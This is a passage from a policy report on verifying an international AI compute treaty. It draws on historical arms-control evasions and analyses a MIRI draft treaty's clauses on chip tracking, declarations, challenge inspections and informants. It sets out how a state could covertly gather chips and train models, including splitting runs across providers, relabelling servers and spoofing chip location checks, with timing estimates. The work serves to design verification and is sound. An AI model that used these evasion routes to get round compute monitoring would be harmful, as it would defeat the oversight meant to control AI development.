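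Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds two reasons why responses are slow in treaties with many members. The first is that most members are not threatened by a given violation. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The second is that allies had come to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union was using toxin weapons in Asia, though Roberts suspects that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, find that states tend to be similarly reluctant to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect.

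Al Kibar is the exception, because Israel bombed the reactor within months of the photographs reaching American officials. But Israel acted alone and outside the treaty, and its quick strike left inspectors without most of the evidence.

### What hosts gained, and what skilled people carried

Only five of the ten cases had a foreign host, and in most of those the host had something to gain. The Soviet Union got tank designs and chemical plants, Finland got a submarine, and Malaysia gets a large part of its new investment from data centres. Libya's centrifuges fit this pattern least well. The factory near Kuala Lumpur earned about $3.4 million from its order, but nothing published shows that the Malaysian government knew about it or benefited. Goods that look ordinary can pass through a country whose government has no reason to protect the trade, so a treaty cannot rely on hosts noticing them.

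The cases also suggest that limits on hardware do not stop people from keeping their skills or taking them abroad. German submarine designers went to The Hague, and Khan carried centrifuge designs to Pakistan. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq lost its weapons and equipment but kept the people who could have restarted the work, according to Coe and Vaynman. Libya, by contrast, had thousands of centrifuge parts in unopened boxes but too few people who could have used them, and this shortage of skill protected the treaty better than the controls on hardware did.

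China has plenty of engineers who can train a large model. Chips are scarcer, so a limit on them should restrict China more than the submarine ban restricted Germany. Some researchers want to restrict the skills as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including some aimed at covert projects.

### The evasions nobody found

Every evasion in the table is one that somebody discovered. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clear clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. To get the true total, one has to divide by the share that investigators find:

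true number = number found ÷ share found

Four discoveries imply four or five programmes in total if 90% of programmes are found, and eight if half are found. The detection rate can't be determined from the discoveries alone.

Failed evasions are under-reported too. A government that gives up after two years, or stops when an ambassador raises the matter privately, leaves little evidence for historians. Counting such cases would make evasion look shorter and less successful, while counting undiscovered evasions would do the opposite. The median of seven and a half years could therefore be too high or too low.

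The table also omits false alarms, one of which led to a war. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman write that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption and, because Iraq was good at concealment, did not expect to find direct evidence.

The bias affects some patterns more than others. It badly weakens the pattern about insiders, because a programme whose staff stayed loyal is less likely to be in the table. It hardly affects the pattern in what happened after detection, since only a discovered evasion can provoke a response, though responses made in private may be missing. The cases also prove that certain things are possible, whatever cases are missing. For example, inspectors can count a country's declared uranium correctly while that country builds an undeclared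 plant.

After the governments of Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and Syria fell, investigators got into archives or sites and usually found more than outsiders had known, including the Syrian fuel rods and Libya's mustard munitions. Iraq in 2003 is the main exception. Governments still in power may have just as much to hide.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could have avoided many of these failures by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman explain why they seldom do, using a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other decides how to respond. Inspections have to be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more intrusion than the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections didn't carry this risk,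 a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

The second limit applied to Iraq in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow its government. Iran made a similar complaint in November 2026, after attacks on plants it had declared. A government with nothing to hide can therefore still obstruct inspectors, so obstruction is poor evidence of cheating.

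*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Nuclear plants making bomb material look much like those making reactor fuel, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else, and states accepted intrusive inspections. Where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, inspectors have to look closely and will see a great deal they should not. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since about 1970 in it. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

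They expect AI to end up in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. That conclusion is about military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in code, and it does not fully apply to a limit on compute. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, and an inspector enforcing a cap on training has to establish how large a run was, whatever its purpose.

The number of chips a customer has helps identify possible violators only when the cap is high, because few customers then have enough to break it. A few hundred H100s could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, and many companies use that many for ordinary reasons. A low cap therefore puts compute back in the dead zone, because size no longer separates possible violators from ordinary users.

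Data centres also hold the secrets of everyone who rents space in them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks cryptography can reduce that problem by letting an inspector run an agreed check on private data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Harack warns that today's commercial technology was not built to withstand a determined great power, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. In a later book, Vaynman finds that rivals sometimes accept intensive verification as a calculated risk, especially when one of them is going through domestic political change.

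### Where compute is easier to control

Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate, and a laboratory can grow a large stock of anthrax from a tiny sample. Frontier AI chips can't be made in such ways. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory for them is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. If inspectors track every new chip, they therefore need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

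Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Large clusters need a lot of power, but the power needed for a given amount of computing falls each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After five years at that rate, the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts (130 ÷ 1.6⁵) instead of 130, which is close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Only new chips bring this saving, so tracking them to keep them out of hidden sites also keeps those sites easier to detect.

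Data centres are also easy to shut down. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain to protect it, and the vulnerability of data centres gives their owners a reason to bury them too and to keep their locations from inspectors.

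### Where compute is harder to control

After Libya gave up its programme, British and American teams flew the centrifuge equipment out of the country. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that a state can copy and store anywhere, so closing the data centre after the run has finished does not undo the violation. Inspectors therefore have to find the run before it ends.

The computing power needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant observes that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. A hidden stock of chips therefore becomes more capable even if no chips are added, as long as researchers elsewhere keep publishing better methods.

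Rules on AI compute therefore become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 1997 procedures still largely work, with AI, where capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

Past evasions mostly took years to produce anything useful, so even slow detection had a chance of catching them in time. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a country six months behind that secretly resumes work at the start of the agreement, while the leader stays paused, catches up in 12 months. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, catching up would take only 8.6 months if the country resumed work after one year, and 5.7 if it did so after two. Detection and response must both fit within that time. With Gan's illustrative monitoring costs, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

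Detection in the treaty cases looks too slow for this. Half the cases drew suspicion within four years. If the chance of discovery were the same every month, the chance within 12 months would be 1 − 0.5^(12/48), or 16%, and within 5.7 months it would be 8%. In Gan's model, cheating is deterred only if the chance of detection reaches 32%. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and biased and Gan assumes that the cheat uses its whole national programme, which would be much harder to conceal than a hidden cluster. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, though in the model's example the leader restarts and still finishes first.

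### Gathering the chips and running them

An evader has to collect chips before it can use them, and collecting them can take much longer than the run. Suppose a hidden project starts with no chips, receives 50,000 H100s a year and puts each one to work on arrival. The number of chips grows steadily, so on average it has half its final number at work:

total FLOP = ½ × chips arriving per day × FLOP per chip per day × days²

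The time to reach each cap is based on 137 chips arriving each day and 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per chip per day. The middle column shows the time for a state that already has 100,000 hidden H100s.

| Cap | 100,000 H100s already hidden | None at first, 50,000 a year arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 21 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 65 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 7 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 21 months |

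The rate of 50,000 a year assumes fairly tight controls, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At ten times that rate, the times in the last column fall by about two-thirds. Neither column includes the time to build the site.

Better algorithms also help a state less if it is still collecting chips than if it already has a hidden stock. If the computing needed for a given model halves, the state with the stock finishes in half the time, while the one still collecting chips cuts its time by only about 30%.

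Collecting chips gradually also gives inspectors many more chances to notice the project. Someone has to divert, relabel and deliver 137 chips, or about 17 servers, every day. If inspectors have a one in 500 chance of noticing something each day, they have a 34% chance of catching the project over the seven months it takes to reach 10²⁶ FLOP starting with no chips. That is just above the level that deters cheating in Gan's example. A state that hides 100,000 chips before it signs the agreement needs only a 29-day run, which gives inspectors a 6% chance.

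## Treaty provisions that would close these routes

Researchers have drafted clauses against most of these evasions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a technical body under it would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

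### Rules that follow companies abroad

The Treaty of Versailles banned German military missions abroad, but no inspector was assigned to enforce it, and the ban did not clearly cover a Dutch design firm owned by German shipyards. A compute agreement would have to hold companies responsible for their training runs in any country.

The draft only partly does this. Article IV requires each state to prevent forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but it is unclear whether a state is responsible for a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement. Article VIII reaches further, but it covers only research. It bars members from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying chips for banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and they want all three states to be responsible.

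The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clearer rule that requires each member to make violating the treaty's ban a crime for its own citizens anywhere in the world. A compute agreement could copy this rule and extend it to companies and the subsidiaries they control. Members would still have to pass the laws, and Malaysia took six years to pass those required by Resolution 1540.

Such a rule could criminalise scientists for teaching or moving abroad. MIRI wants researchers who break it to risk arrest even if they have moved to a non-member state. It argues that the rule would affect few people, perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, and that governments could fund safer jobs for them, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. This makes the rule practical but does not answer the objection that it restricts liberty.

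A ban on helping with training runs above the cap would be easier to defend, because anyone who rents thousands of chips does so deliberately. But it would not cover most research. MIRI cites early work that found researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100s.

### Declarations by host states and cloud providers

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Under the draft, the state hosting the computers would report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it began and submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The draft also caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, so a company could not rent a cluster to greatly improve a model it had downloaded.

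The low reporting threshold makes it harder to split a run among providers, because an evader would have to divide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into at least a hundred pieces to keep each one too small to report. The register of clusters, which states would update every 90 days, lists locations and serial numbers but not customers. To close this gap, providers should also have to name each customer's ultimate owner, as is expected under the new American rule on remote access, and one body should add up each owner's totals across providers.

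Companies would reasonably object that this exposes their secrets. The draft keeps training data at the site and bars inspectors from removing storage devices. But it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. A French company's training code could therefore reach two governments whose own companies compete with it. The agreement would be more acceptable if the technical body kept the code and told both governments only whether the run had complied.

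### Tracking chips from the factory

A. Q. Khan's traders relabelled goods in Dubai, and the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved serial numbers onto dummy servers. Article VI of the draft would start tracking chips earlier, in the factories that make the processors and memory, and continue until they were installed at a declared site. States would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

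Inspectors have watched factories this closely before. For thirteen years, Andersson Sundén and colleagues write, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would similarly let chip makers sell only to licensed customers and have auditors from both countries check compliance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

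Location checks would help after a chip leaves the factory, but they depend on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who copied the key could use a device near the checking server to answer for a chip in another country. Owners of today's chips could also refuse to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. They think engineers could add such mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

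For chips already in use, the draft relies on sales records, inspections and interviews, and starts with the largest clusters. The times below are shorter than those earlier in the report because they assume that chips calculate with lower-precision numbers.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
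| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule would bring each size of cluster under monitoring just before it could finish a forbidden training run begun on the first day. But it contradicts Article V, which gives states 120 days to do this for every cluster above 16 H100s. A state that kept to the schedule could be in breach of Article V for about twenty months, and its rivals could use that against it.

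The paperwork would cost money, but Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already requires manufacturers of controlled medicines, and the pharmacies that buy from them, to register and submit to inspection. That is a fair answer on cost, though less reassuring about leaks, since plenty of those medicines reach the illegal market. MIRI's post on covert projects gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents that would escape monitoring.

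### Gathering chips into monitored sites

The British and American teams that visited Soviet institutes in 1991 found suspicious equipment, but their hosts had a civilian explanation for each item. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites makes possession the offence, so inspectors who found a hidden cluster would not need to show what it was for.

Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are, and all owners would still own their chips. Inspectors could use cameras and power measurements, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips that they could not check would have to be switched off.

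Armed forces will not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, so Article VII allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with less physical access and more automatic monitoring. Any agreement will probably need this concession, but a state that wanted to cheat would choose these sites. Russia's military biological institutes stayed closed throughout the trilateral process. As a partial remedy, inspectors could require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Checking the cables would reveal very little, and inspectors would not need to see the data. This remedy will weaken over time as training methods come to need less communication between chips.

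Iran's experience suggests another objection, that a declared site is a target. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in one place are easier to disable. The United States and China would be exposed to each other, and each probably already knows where the other's largest data centres are. A small state would be exposed to both and could not threaten either to a similar degree.

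Ordinary users also have reason to worry, at least under the AI Futures Project's Plan A. A critic points out that the plan gives governments physical access to almost everything people ask an AI, in readable form. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if much more of this use were private. A limit on training needs less access, because inspectors can rule out large runs without reading conversations.

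### Short-notice inspection of undeclared places

Iraq hid a production plant in a military zone that inspectors had no reason to visit. The draft lets any member request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This matters because chips, once removed, leave nothing like the uranium particles that exposed Iran's workshop. An emptied building would still have its cooling and power equipment, but this would be weaker evidence.

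A serious flaw in the draft is that the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory or of a client state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member has ever requested one.

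States hesitate to accuse a great power's client, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that don't require an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. An inspection would follow automatically if the data showed an anomaly, such as an unregistered warehouse drawing a steady ten megawatts. The Additional Protocol already lets nuclear inspectors follow up questions without accusing anyone, but the agency still has to decide to do so.

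An automatic trigger would produce false alarms. Suppose it covers 10,000 buildings in one country, five of which hide chips, and in a year it flags three of those five and 1% of the innocent buildings. Inspectors would have about 103 alarms, only three of them real, and the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. They would need a simpler first check, such as asking for equipment invoices and a live video tour. If that check cleared 90% of the innocent buildings and none of the three that hide chips, about 13 buildings would be left to inspect, including those three.

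A state could still refuse to admit inspectors. But the trigger makes it harder for a great power to shield a client state quietly, because the refusal would be on record and no rival government would have made the accusation.

Inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 300 specialists at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about an eighth of the cost of ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia.

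The draft also bans deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote monitoring, which would have made the false roof at Al Kibar a violation in itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found seven such bans, all in treaties between two states. Proving intent would be harder for a data centre than for a reactor, because an ordinary warehouse roof would also hide the computers inside.

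### Protecting and rewarding informants

Vladimir Pasechnik and the Iraqi defector came forward without any treaty to protect them. Article X would ban retaliation against informants and their families, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and require members to offer asylum. Suppliers and contractors would have the same protection as employees.

The draft stops short of paying informants because, as Scher and colleagues note, governments may see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them. A shared reward fund that paid only after an inspection confirmed the tip would partly answer that objection and discourage fabricated tips.

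Asylum helps only people who can leave. Article IX provides for interviews with AI researchers but lets the researcher's own government oversee them, and few people would reveal a secret project with an official in the room. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without Iraqi observers and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. A compute agreement should include the same right.

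### Non-members and smaller members

The Soviet Union could host German bases because it had not signed the Treaty of Versailles. To close this route, the draft would have members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that do not join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. Under the draft, non-members could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor those chips.

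MIRI would add a ban on importing AI services from non-members, and would offer members access to shared computing. It expects non-members' existing chips to wear out, but that may take years, and a country with many chips could do a lot of training in the meantime. The countries that already own many chips therefore have to join at the start.

Smaller states could fairly call these terms unequal. Council members would pay the regular budget, which is a real concession, and MIRI wants richer members to help poorer ones with other costs. But the Council alone could amend the agreement, so Malaysia might be bound by a change it never voted for. A member that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Countries such as Malaysia would have more reason to sign if amendments also needed consent from a majority of states that host large data centres.

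### An agreed ladder of responses

The Security Council took no action over Syria's reactor, and nobody answered the last letter in the trilateral process on biological weapons. The draft sets deadlines to prevent such inaction. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes.

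This could work against a small state, but not against the United States or China, because each would have a vote on the Council, which decides by consensus. Any member could still act alone on "credible evidence", and the Council would review the action only afterwards. Between the two main powers, the draft therefore mostly lists things that either could do without a treaty. It adds a promise not to retaliate, which a government might not keep just after its data centre had been bombed.

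The evidence might also be wrong, as it was before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The draft says states should use force only as a last resort, proportionately and with a public explanation. But it makes an exception for emergencies, and it presumes that anyone who trains above the cap without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Since 10,000 H100s can pass the cap in days, almost any large violation could look like an emergency.

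Plan A has a similar gap. It relies on each side being able to destroy the other's computing, and the critic of the AI Futures Project objects that it includes no procedure for settling disputes before either side does so. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous, and they disagree. The author who replied said the group had debated how much structure to impose and would adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

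Some steps could take effect without a vote. If a state refused an inspection, chip deliveries to it could stop after ten days, and the other side could resume an equal amount of training after thirty. Iklé would have said that equal treatment leaves the cheat no worse off, so deliveries should stay suspended for a time after the dispute ends. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which new chips work only while several countries keep renewing their approval. A great power could not block this with a veto, but it could abuse the power to switch off a rival's chips.

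### Existing tools and new hardware

Most of these provisions could begin with people, records and laws.

| Provision | Could start with existing tools | Needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies abroad | National criminal law | Nothing |
| Declarations | Billing records, ownership checks | Private checks of what a customer computed |
| Chip tracking | Factory inspectors, transfer permits | Secure location checks |
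| Monitored sites | Inspectors, power meters, slow cables, switching off | Chips that can prove what they ran |
| Short-notice inspection | Inspectors, customs and power data | Tested automatic triggers |
| Informants | Asylum, rewards | Nothing |
| Non-members | Export controls | Nothing |
| Responses | Sanctions, halted deliveries | Chips that need several countries' approval |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough. This is most true of the right-hand column. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. A newer design, described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, does not need chips that both sides trust. Guards would control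 access to the site, devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and separate computers with no outside connection would check the record.

Governments could test such a system before agreeing on any cap. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to jointly prepare verification measures.
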